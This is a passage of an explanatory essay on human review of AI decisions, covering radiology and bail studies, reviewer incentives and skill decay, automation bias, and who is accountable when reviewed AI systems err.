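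Agarwal and colleagues explain it with a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

log(updated odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. For correct updating, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to the radiologist's own reading. The researchers estimated d at 0.88 and b at 0.26.

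The first error is giving the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply those odds by 4. The correct answer is even odds, or 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 30%.

The second error is treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it is based on the same X-ray. Suppose a disease appears in 10% of X-rays. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%, and the AI then gives 30%. That 30% may be a reason to lower the estimate, because if the shadow were really disease, an AI analyzing the same shadow would probably have given a higher number. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent would instead raise the estimate, because 30% is three times the usual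 rate. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in their model, radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still benefit from seeing it, though less than they could. Seeing the AI makes decisions worse when radiologists also double-count the X-ray, and telling them to trust the AI more would not fix that.

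The researchers then worked out who should read each X-ray, given the AI's prediction, a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time and a range of costs for a missed disease. For airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), the AI should read almost everything if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Radiologists did better than the AI where its prediction was uncertain, but showing them the prediction reduced that advantage.

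*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions the model got right, but the gain on the questions it got wrong was not significant. Yet an organisation that sends uncertain cases to a person relies on that person to get right the cases the model gets wrong.

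The case for assigning each X-ray to either the AI or a radiologist has limits. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that gave only probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for generative AI, which can discuss a case. The radiologists had little time to learn where this AI was weak. The reference standard was the opinion of experts who had seen the clinical history, which put the AI at some disadvantage.

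### Judges who override a risk score

People may check an AI more carefully when the decision is real. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offense, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

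A judge may override the algorithm because it has ranked people wrongly, or only because the judge wants to release more or fewer people. To separate these, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the results with those of releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as safest. This keeps a badly chosen threshold, which Dane County's formula seems to have had, from affecting the comparison. It also removes the need to choose ℓ, because when two methods release the same number of people, the one with less misconduct also jails fewer people needlessly.

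The researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had, to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. For the defendants below each risk score, they extrapolated the trend across stricter and more lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who would release all of those defendants.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding it at random.

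The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, none of which the algorithm used, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the weaker judges, but not the better ones, also released fewer people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release.

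So a reviewer can improve on an algorithm that beats most of their colleagues, but that reviewer is hard to find. With about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm. Their estimates were too imprecise to identify which ones, so the court could not have reserved overrides for the best 10%.

These judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Reviewers who spend longer with a person may have more to add. The algorithm was also a simple points system, so a modern one would be harder to beat.

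### Whether AI alone beats every combination

The evidence above supports a narrower version of the claim in *JAMA* that AI alone beats human-AI hybrids once it is "consistently superior" to humans alone. When the AI is more accurate and a person has the final word on every case, the person will probably make the results worse. The −0.54 result, the lie-detection experiment and the bail study all support this, and they involved different kinds of people doing different tasks.

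Whether the broader claim is true depends on what "consistently" means. If the AI is better than its reviewers in every kind of case they could identify, including the cases where they disagree with it, then no override policy can improve accuracy, and the claim is true almost by definition. If the AI is only better on average, the claim doesn't follow. In the radiology experiment, the AI was better than most radiologists on average, yet the most accurate arrangement still sent about half of the cases to people.

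That arrangement is also a hybrid, but the meta-analyses contain very few like it. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the task in advance between the person and the AI. They gave a synergy of +0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to +0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the task helps. In the 2026 update, dividing the task was associated with greater synergy, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison was exploratory and does not establish a cause. The literature has mostly tested the way of combining people and AI that most sign-off rules require.

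The clinical evidence against human review is weaker than the *JAMA* essay suggests. According to Medical Economics, the review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This does not show that the teams did worse, and a check that leaves accuracy unchanged would be easy to justify if it had any other benefit. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports another comparison used in the essay, in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians using it had a median score of 76%. But using a model to help make a diagnosis is a different task from checking a finished one. Emanuel and colleagues also make an exception for radiology, where they accept that people and AI still work best together.

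In the 2024 meta-analysis, I² for synergy was 97.7%, which means that nearly all the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The interval from −0.71 to −0.37 applies only to the average effect, and the range for single workplaces, such as a hospital, is much wider. The experiments also included many crowdworkers and students.

A hospital that has shown its AI to be more accurate than its reviewers should therefore expect sign-off on every case to lower accuracy somewhat, and should check whether it does by comparing the AI's original answers with the final ones. This takes less work than it might seem, because blinded graders only need to score the overrides. In the worked example, they would score 58 of 1,000 cases. If only 20 of those overrides were corrections, the hospital could conclude that reviewers were lowering accuracy, because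 chance would be unlikely to explain the result.

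## Why reviewers catch fewer errors as systems improve

The worked example above kept the reviewer's correction rate fixed, but real reviewers will probably correct a smaller share of errors as the system improves. When errors are rare, reviewers have less reason to doubt any particular answer, gain less from looking for mistakes, and get less practice at doing the work themselves. When a system takes over open-ended work such as writing reports, a proper check can take about as long as doing the job.

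### Rare errors and the readiness to object

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Applied to review, the theory distinguishes between a reviewer's skill at telling wrong outputs from right ones and their general readiness to object.

Suppose each output arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. The reviewer objects whenever the suspicion passes a threshold. Skill, written d′, is the gap between the average suspicion for wrong outputs and the average for right ones, measured in standard deviations. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, and every objection either fixes a wrong answer or spoils a right one, then

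z(c) = z(w) + d′

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the curve. Reviewers who lower their threshold raise both c and w without becoming any more skilled. In an example from Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, reviewers who go from objecting to 5% of good work to objecting to 20% of it catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

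A sensible reviewer sets the threshold according to how often the system is wrong. The reviewer in the earlier example, who corrected 40% of wrong answers and spoiled 4% of right ones, has a d′ of about 1.5. Suppose that reviewer keeps the same skill, counts all errors alike, and chooses the threshold that makes the final answers as accurate as possible:

| System's accuracy | Wrong answers corrected (c) | Right answers spoiled (w) |
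|---|---|---|
| 80% | 43% | 4.7% |
| 90% | 24% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 1% | under 0.01% |

Even a diligent, alert reviewer can catch fewer errors as a system improves. When a system is right 99% of the time, a suspicious-looking answer is still usually right, so the best policy is to leave nearly everything alone. A reviewer who follows this policy never lowers accuracy, but adds only a quarter of a percentage point when the system is 95% accurate and almost nothing when it is 99% accurate. If a missed error does much more harm than a wrongful override, the reviewer should override on weaker suspicion, which will catch more errors but also override more correct answers.

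So it is reasonable to accept more answers from a better system. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept them without enough scrutiny, even when other information contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap may be due to correct suggestions improving the radiologists' ratings. Still, these errors gave the radiologists far more chances to become suspicious than a good system would.

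This is compatible with the evidence that radiologists give an AI's predictions too little weight and that judges override a risk score too often. People who are bad at spotting a system's errors can accept many wrong answers and also reject many right ones. Physicians did both in a recent trial.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) reports a trial in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the last. In the last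 block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

In the first block, the physicians were right 81% of the time, so they must have rejected at least 9% of the AI's right answers. They would have done better by accepting every answer. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and the physicians were right 58% of the time. Only two answers were possible, so they must have accepted 42% of the AI's errors. In the last three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians did unaided.

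The unaided figures come from the half of participants who had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their own. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help people catch the AI's errors. These physicians' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the start, but they changed correct answers to agree with the AI. In the last block, their final answers were 52% accurate, close to a coin toss, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. That gap could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that answering first helped.

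The physicians' confidence in their first answers fell before their trust in the AI did, although those answers had not got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% contributed to this. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 did.

The decline happened over 40 recordings in the trial but might take months in a hospital. All the participants went through the blocks in the same order, so fatigue may have affected the results, and none of them had a patient to examine. The mismatched pictures may have confused people as well as warned them. But busy clinicians who had relied on a system for months would probably find a subtler decline harder to notice.

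Seeing patients' outcomes may not be enough to correct misplaced trust in an AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. In one of their two experiments, the treatment had no effect on any patient, but the physicians did not realise this even though they had the information to do so.

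### The price of vigilance

Checking takes effort, and a reviewer of a very accurate system rarely finds an error. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon analyzed how this affects pay in a 2025 paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*.

Suppose a hospital can't see how hard its reviewers work, so it pays them a bonus for each final answer that turns out to be right. A reviewer who approves everything unread still collects the bonus whenever the AI is right. Careful checking raises the chance of a bonus only in cases where the AI is wrong and the reviewer would catch it. Checking is therefore worth the reviewer's while only if

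bonus ≥ cost of checking / ((1 − a) × c)

Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful check at $2, and the check catches half of the errors. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus for a correct final answer has to be at least $40 per case when the AI is 90% accurate, $400 at 99%, and $4,000 at 99.9%. The hospital pays it on nearly every case, because nearly every answer is right even without a careful check.

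*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows in a related model that tiny differences in checking ability can lead rational workers to behave very differently. In the example, with a 90% accurate AI and a $41 bonus, a reviewer who catches half of the errors gains slightly by checking, while one who catches 48% does better by approving everything.

A more sophisticated bonus doesn't solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers, the pay needed to sustain any fixed level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The result covers bonuses based on spot checks, long runs of right answers, and comparisons with other reviewers. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum pay rises a hundredfold for simple bonuses,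 but the proven minimum for the most general schemes only triples, at least for reviewers who value every extra dollar equally. The proof assumes that pay cannot go below zero, so it doesn't cover fines or lawsuits, which raise the question of blame discussed in the next section.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. The organisation replaces a small share of the AI's answers with wrong ones, or adds old cases that the AI got wrong, and pays reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the reviewer catches half of them, an $80 bonus is enough to make a $2 check worthwhile. The bonuses cost the organisation an average of $2 per case, however accurate the AI becomes.

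This makes vigilance affordable, but real errors remain just as rare. At 99.9% accuracy, a reviewer who catches half of them finds one in every 2,000 cases, so the organisation pays about $4,000 in bonuses for each real error caught. That may be well worth paying when the error is a missed cancer, but far too much when it is a misfiled form. Planting errors should also make reviewers more willing to object in general, and so raise w. The model omits this effect because it is built on the assumption that effort can fix answers but never spoil them. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated reviewers, so it still needs a trial with real ones.

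Most physicians and judges don't earn a bonus for each right answer, and many would check carefully out of professional pride. But the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, in its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, says that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That is plausible for someone with a long queue, but Bastani and Cachon assume it in their model rather than show it. More usefully, the summary says that people can check with less effort when they can tell where the AI is likely to fail. An AI with predictable weaknesses may therefore be easier to supervise than one whose rare errors could be anywhere.

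Reviewers also have to judge the AI's accuracy correctly. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited effort among projects. The joint results improve with the AI if workers judge it correctly, but workers who overrate it may withdraw so much effort that a better AI makes the joint results worse.

### Skill that fades without practice

Even reviewers with every reason to look may lose the ability to see what is wrong. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. Routing work through people lowers today's output, and leaving it to the AI erodes the skill that the firm will need when the AI fails. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, builds on that model to calculate h, the share of work that people must do themselves to keep their skill constant:

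h = γ / (φπ + γ)

π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. The formula amounts to setting what people learn (φπh) equal to what they lose on the work they leave to the AI (γ(1 − h)). Bauer's estimates give an h of 75% for software development, where π is 0.30, and 92% for radiology, where π is 0.10. If π for radiology fell to 0.01 and nothing else changed, h would rise to about 99%, and the AI would do so little of the work that there would be little reason for buying it.

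The result depends on assuming that people learn only from cases where the AI fails, which is hard to believe of radiology. Someone who reads a scan unaided and later learns the diagnosis gets practice whether or not the AI would have been right. If every case taught something, π would drop out of the formula, and the share of cases people had to work would stay the same however reliable the AI became. Singh and colleagues make the milder claim that workers build skill best alongside a system that mostly works but occasionally fails. It seems safe to conclude that people need to work some cases themselves regularly, but not that they need to work 92% of cases.

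An organisation may also choose to give its staff less practice as its tools improve, because skilled staff add less when the tools are working. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a simulated organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated tool. With the least informative tool, the staff and tool together catch 86.8% of errors, and the staff still catch 75% when the tool first breaks down. With the most informative tool, they catch 99.3% together, but the organisation stops routine practice and the staff catch only 21.5% when the tool breaks down. The organisation anticipates this drop and accepts it because breakdowns are too rare to justify routine practice.

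The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI that spots polyps, experienced endoscopists working without it found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, was observational, so changes in the patients or in the endoscopists' effort could explain some of the fall. Bauer notes that the paper has a published correction and that other researchers have disputed the claim that AI caused the fall.

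Gan and Gan review the longer record from aviation. Among 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted manual approach performance better than total experience did. Pilots who relied on automation also retained their hand-flying skills better than the mental skills that manual flight requires. That is bad news for reviewers, whose work depends almost entirely on mental skills. US rules require airline pilots to make at least three takeoffs and landings every 90 days, and reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts each quarter. Few hospitals or courts that use AI have similar requirements for their reviewers.

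### When checking means doing the work again

Incentives and skill matter less if a reviewer can confirm an answer at a glance. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that this is becoming harder for police forces as they move from purpose-built systems to general-purpose ones. A face-matching system answers a fixed question, and an officer can check the answer by comparing the two photographs. A language model might summarise a witness statement or analyse an intelligence file. Its summary can mislead even if every sentence is true, because the model left out a detail that clears a suspect.

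An officer who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission. To find it, the officer has to read the original statement and decide what matters in it, which is the work the model was supposed to save. If the force has already counted those hours as saved, the officer probably won't have the time. The extra reading also makes the pay problem worse, because the bonus needed to motivate a check rises with the effort of checking.

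Relins and Birks want a pause on using general-purpose AI in operational policing until adequate evidence exists. Their argument is strong for summaries and assessments, where omissions matter and there is no agreed standard for a correct output. It is weaker where checking the work is much quicker than doing it. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a cited case exists, though finding the right case might have taken all afternoon. Reviewing for invented citations makes sense, but real citations don't show that the legal argument is sound.

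### Training, explanations and forming a view first

The usual response to automation bias is to train people about it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, or 14 points lower after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in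 both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general. The objection is a good one, because to show a bias towards automation, the researchers would have needed another group that got the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. A group with no advice would also have shown whether the flawed recommendations left physicians worse off than if they had worked alone. But an organisation that relies on review needs its reviewers to catch the AI's errors, whether or not they would have believed the same errors in a textbook.

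The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but physicians still didn't reliably catch errors, even when half of the cases contained them. Gan and Gan report that a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey similarly found that training and instructions had not prevented automation bias, even in experts.

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that human-AI combinations did not do significantly better when the AI explained its answers. Explanations from language models could even do harm. Relins and Birks warn that a fluent rationale only appears to explain how the model reached its answer, and a reviewer who finds it convincing has less reason to look at the evidence.

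Telling reviewers where the AI tends to fail looks more promising. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 people in which stating the system's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues) describes a follow-up trial with 72 physicians, some of whom saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians did not catch the errors entirely on their own.

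Having reviewers form their own view first failed in the heart-sound trial, although an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found that this kind of step can reduce over-reliance on AI. It may still be worthwhile for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues note that it could help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes more time per case. It also records each reviewer's opinion before they see the AI's answer, so a hospital can check whether its reviewers' unaided accuracy is slipping. A hospital could get both benefits by asking for first opinions on only a sample of cases.

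## Accountability: who answers for the decision

Reviewers who correct few errors may still be worth having if they ensure that someone answers for the decision. But "answers for" can mean several things, and having a reviewer sign off may achieve only one of them.

Suppose an AI system recommends too high a dose of a blood thinner, a physician signs off on it, and the patient has a serious bleed. Being *morally responsible* for the bleed means deserving blame for it. Philosophers usually say that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. *Answerability* is the duty to explain the decision, which here means telling the patient what went wrong and why. *Legal liability* is the duty to pay compensation or a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on people who did nothing wrong. *Professional sanctions* are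 the reprimands, suspensions and bans that a licensing body can impose on its members.

Compensation, blame and the job of explaining the error can fall on different people. The hospital may pay the patient even though nobody deserves blame, and its medical director may explain the error without having been involved in the case.

### The argument for judging every case

The argument that accountability requires human review goes like this:

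1. Someone must answer for every high-stakes decision.
2. Only people can answer for decisions.
3. A person can answer only for a decision they have judged.
4. So a person must judge every high-stakes case.

None of these premises is about accuracy. If the argument works, it applies equally to a system that is right 99.9% of the time, so better test results can't refute it. But it works only if "answer" means the same thing in every line.

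### Whether AI causes harms that nobody answers for

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they could have predicted what it would do. If a machine learns, nobody may be able to predict its behaviour well enough for blame to be fair. Society then has to give up such machines or accept a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm and no person meets the conditions for being held responsible.

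Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that this could happen, the commanding officer didn't choose the target, and punishing the machine is pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone bear responsibility for the deaths.

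Both arguments rely on nobody being able to foresee the particular error. But people can be responsible for a risk without knowing whom it will hurt. A hospital that runs 10,000 cases a year through a system with a measured error rate of 1% should expect about 100 wrong answers. It doesn't know which patients will get them, but it can decide whether that number is acceptable and what it owes those patients. Drug companies are in the same position with side effects. This reply is weaker when a system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, because then there may be nobody to blame.

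Champagne and Tonkens (2015) proposed closing the responsibility gap by having a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. An officer can certainly volunteer to explain, compensate or resign, though it seems odd that someone could deserve blame because they volunteered for it. Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover harms involving AI.

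The first premise is therefore reasonable if it means that someone must explain the harm, compensate the victim and try to prevent a repeat, but too strong if it means that someone must always deserve blame. Patients sometimes die even though everyone treating them acted well, and a hospital shouldn't look for someone to blame when that happens.

### Whether only people can answer

A language model can produce an explanation on request, but it has no licence to lose and no money of its own to pay damages. *Beyond the Exam*, an opinion paper on medical AI, argues that tests of a system's ability do not show whether anyone could hold it accountable as they would a physician. It proposes keeping some clinical decisions under human authority however capable AI becomes. Its concern about accountability seems right for current AI systems.

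The argument is less convincing if "people" means individual human beings, because companies also pay damages, lose licences and send officers to testify. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be responsible in its own right. Even if that view is wrong, an injured patient is more likely to get adequate compensation from a hospital's insurer than from a junior doctor's savings.

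### Answering for a decision without judging it

The argument depends most on its third premise, that people can answer only for decisions they have judged. In their influential account of *meaningful human control*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) propose a different standard with two conditions.

Their *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. Suppose a clinic considers a missed heart attack far worse than a needless test. A system that sends patients home whenever a heart attack is merely unlikely doesn't track that reason, even if it is very accurate overall.

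Their *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. A physician who approves recommendations without knowing where the system fails doesn't meet this condition. A medical director who has tested the system, restricted its use and accepted responsibility for the results could meet it without seeing any cases.

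So neither condition requires a person to judge every case, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still require a suitable human somewhere in the chain. A rival view is that the organisation itself can answer for a harmful decision, even if no employee judged it.

Organizations have long been held legally responsible for acts and products that no one reviewed. Employers are generally liable for harm that their staff negligently cause at work, even if no manager reviewed the act. A carmaker can be liable for a defective brake that none of its employees inspected. In hospital laboratories, software releases many routine blood results without anyone looking at them, and the laboratory is still responsible for their quality.

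Hospitals already answer for some of their choices about AI. Medical Economics (2025) reports that US hospitals risk liability if they fail to vet and govern their AI tools properly, although physicians remain liable for their clinical judgment. *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026) reports that new California laws go further by making hospitals, clinics and developers answer for how AI behaves in patient care. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would have states license organisations to provide autonomous care.

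A World Health Organization survey found that only four countries in its European region had liability standards for AI errors, according to *AI liability* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The main objection to relying on organisations is that it can become unclear who is responsible. A vendor may blame the hospital's settings while the hospital blames the vendor's update, and each committee may have approved only its own part. A large company may also treat damages as a running cost and change nothing. An organisation can reduce this problem by naming an executive who answers for the system and has the authority to shut it down. It also needs to record what the system recommended in each case so that it can explain the decision to an injured patient.

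With those arrangements in place, a patient can get an explanation and compensation even if no person judged the case beforehand. The third premise is therefore false for answerability and liability. It's more plausible for moral blame and professional sanctions, since it would be unfair to punish a physician for a decision they had no part in. But that unfairness is a reason to punish only people who took part in a decision, and doesn't show that every decision needs someone to punish.

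### What it takes for a clinician to own a decision

Parsons and Rodman offer a better case for keeping clinicians in charge. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records, but argue that deciding what to do next is a different kind of task because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take.

Trials and guidelines mostly describe the populations that researchers studied. Real patients often have several illnesses, little support at home, or goals that differ from the outcome the trial measured. UVA Research News reports the view that good doctors often depart from the textbook answer for these reasons, and that "someone must answer for that deviation."

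They think that having to answer for a decision also changes how a clinician makes it. A clinician who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve their relationship if things go badly. They contrast this with a system that has "nothing to lose". In their view, clinicians really own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome.

This is a strong argument for having a clinician help choose the treatment. Suppose an 85-year-old can have an operation that offers a good chance of two more years but might leave her unable to live alone. Whether she should have it depends on what she values, so there may be no reference standard for judging whether an AI is more accurate than her doctor. In that case, working through the decision with a clinician causes no measurable loss of accuracy and helps her get care that suits her.

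This is a much weaker argument for having a clinician check a diagnosis. Whether a patient has a blocked artery doesn't depend on her goals or on whether her doctor will see her again. A clinic could let the system make the diagnosis and still have a clinician take responsibility for the treatment.

Parsons and Rodman's standard also rules out much of the review that organisations now rely on. A reviewer who can't tell the system's wrong answers from its right ones may have a large stake in the outcome, because a lawsuit would name them, but their reasoning doesn't usefully affect which errors get through. The only reason they can give for approving a decision is that the system recommended it.

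Even a skilled reviewer can end up in nearly the same position. The reviewer in the earlier example chose the most accurate threshold for objecting, yet caught only about 1% of the errors of a 99% accurate system. The rest went out with the reviewer's signature, but it would make little sense to blame the reviewer for them, because a different threshold would have made the final decisions less accurate.

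Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that agencies may mistake the presence of a person for human judgment. Spatola suggests testing whether reviewers can still detect failures after long exposure to a system, and whether they can really use their power to override it. An organisation that wants to hold reviewers responsible for the system's errors should run these tests first. If its reviewers mostly miss planted errors even with enough time and information, the organisation has no good grounds for blaming them for missing real ones.

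### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who works with an automated system, such as a reviewer, can absorb blame the way a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Responsibility for a failure falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

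In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove, and federal investigators also faulted the company for doing too little about drivers' loss of attention. People's attention predictably lapses when they have to watch a car that nearly always drives well.

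Doctors worry about ending up in the same position. Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims, says they could become a "liability sink". Phillips (2026) explains in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* that doctors may face a negligence claim if they reject a recommendation that turns out to be right or follow one that turns out to be wrong. Patients in England and Wales may be unable to sue anyone under product liability law, because courts there have held that software isn't a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. They can still bring negligence claims against parties other than the doctor, but they must prove fault.

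A reviewer who takes the blame for a system's errors is also useful to whoever bought the system. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They cite Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms and argues that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm. They also say that the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Union has since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Companies therefore had an incentive to describe their systems as having a human in the loop without saying what that person did.

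Human review can reduce accountability. If the reviewer takes the blame, the organisation has less reason to fix the system or explain why it bought it. This depends on the rules, because a court could hold the organisation liable as well as the reviewer. But a sign-off requirement alone doesn't prevent the loss of accountability.

### Signatures at Cigna

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on how the US health insurer Cigna rejected some claims. A computer system called PXDX checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna covered for the patient's diagnosis. When a claim didn't match, the system passed it to a company doctor, who could deny claims in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

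Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that the doctors just clicked and submitted about 50 claims in 10 seconds. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process helped it pay doctors faster and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. The timing matters for patients' health, but a patient whose claim Cigna denied could still be left with the bill.

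Each Cigna denial carried a licensed doctor's name, so officially a person had decided the case. But a patient who asked that doctor for the reason would have learned nothing beyond what was already on the list. A doctor who gave the case no thought might deserve blame for agreeing to work this way, but that blame would be for the practice as a whole, which Cigna designed.

The case shows that an organisation can have a licensed professional approve every decision without getting any professional judgment, so a signature doesn't guarantee accountability. It doesn't show what happens when doctors check a system that is better than they are, because PXDX matched codes against a list and ProPublica didn't compare its accuracy with that of doctors who read the files. Cigna also saved money on each denial, so it had a reason to want fast signatures whether or not the denials were right.

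### How avoiding blame changed bail decisions in Kentucky

Parsons and Rodman are probably right that people decide differently when they know they will have to answer for the result. Whether they decide better depends on which results bring blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studies a change in Kentucky's bail system that separated the effect of blame from the effect of information better than most studies can.

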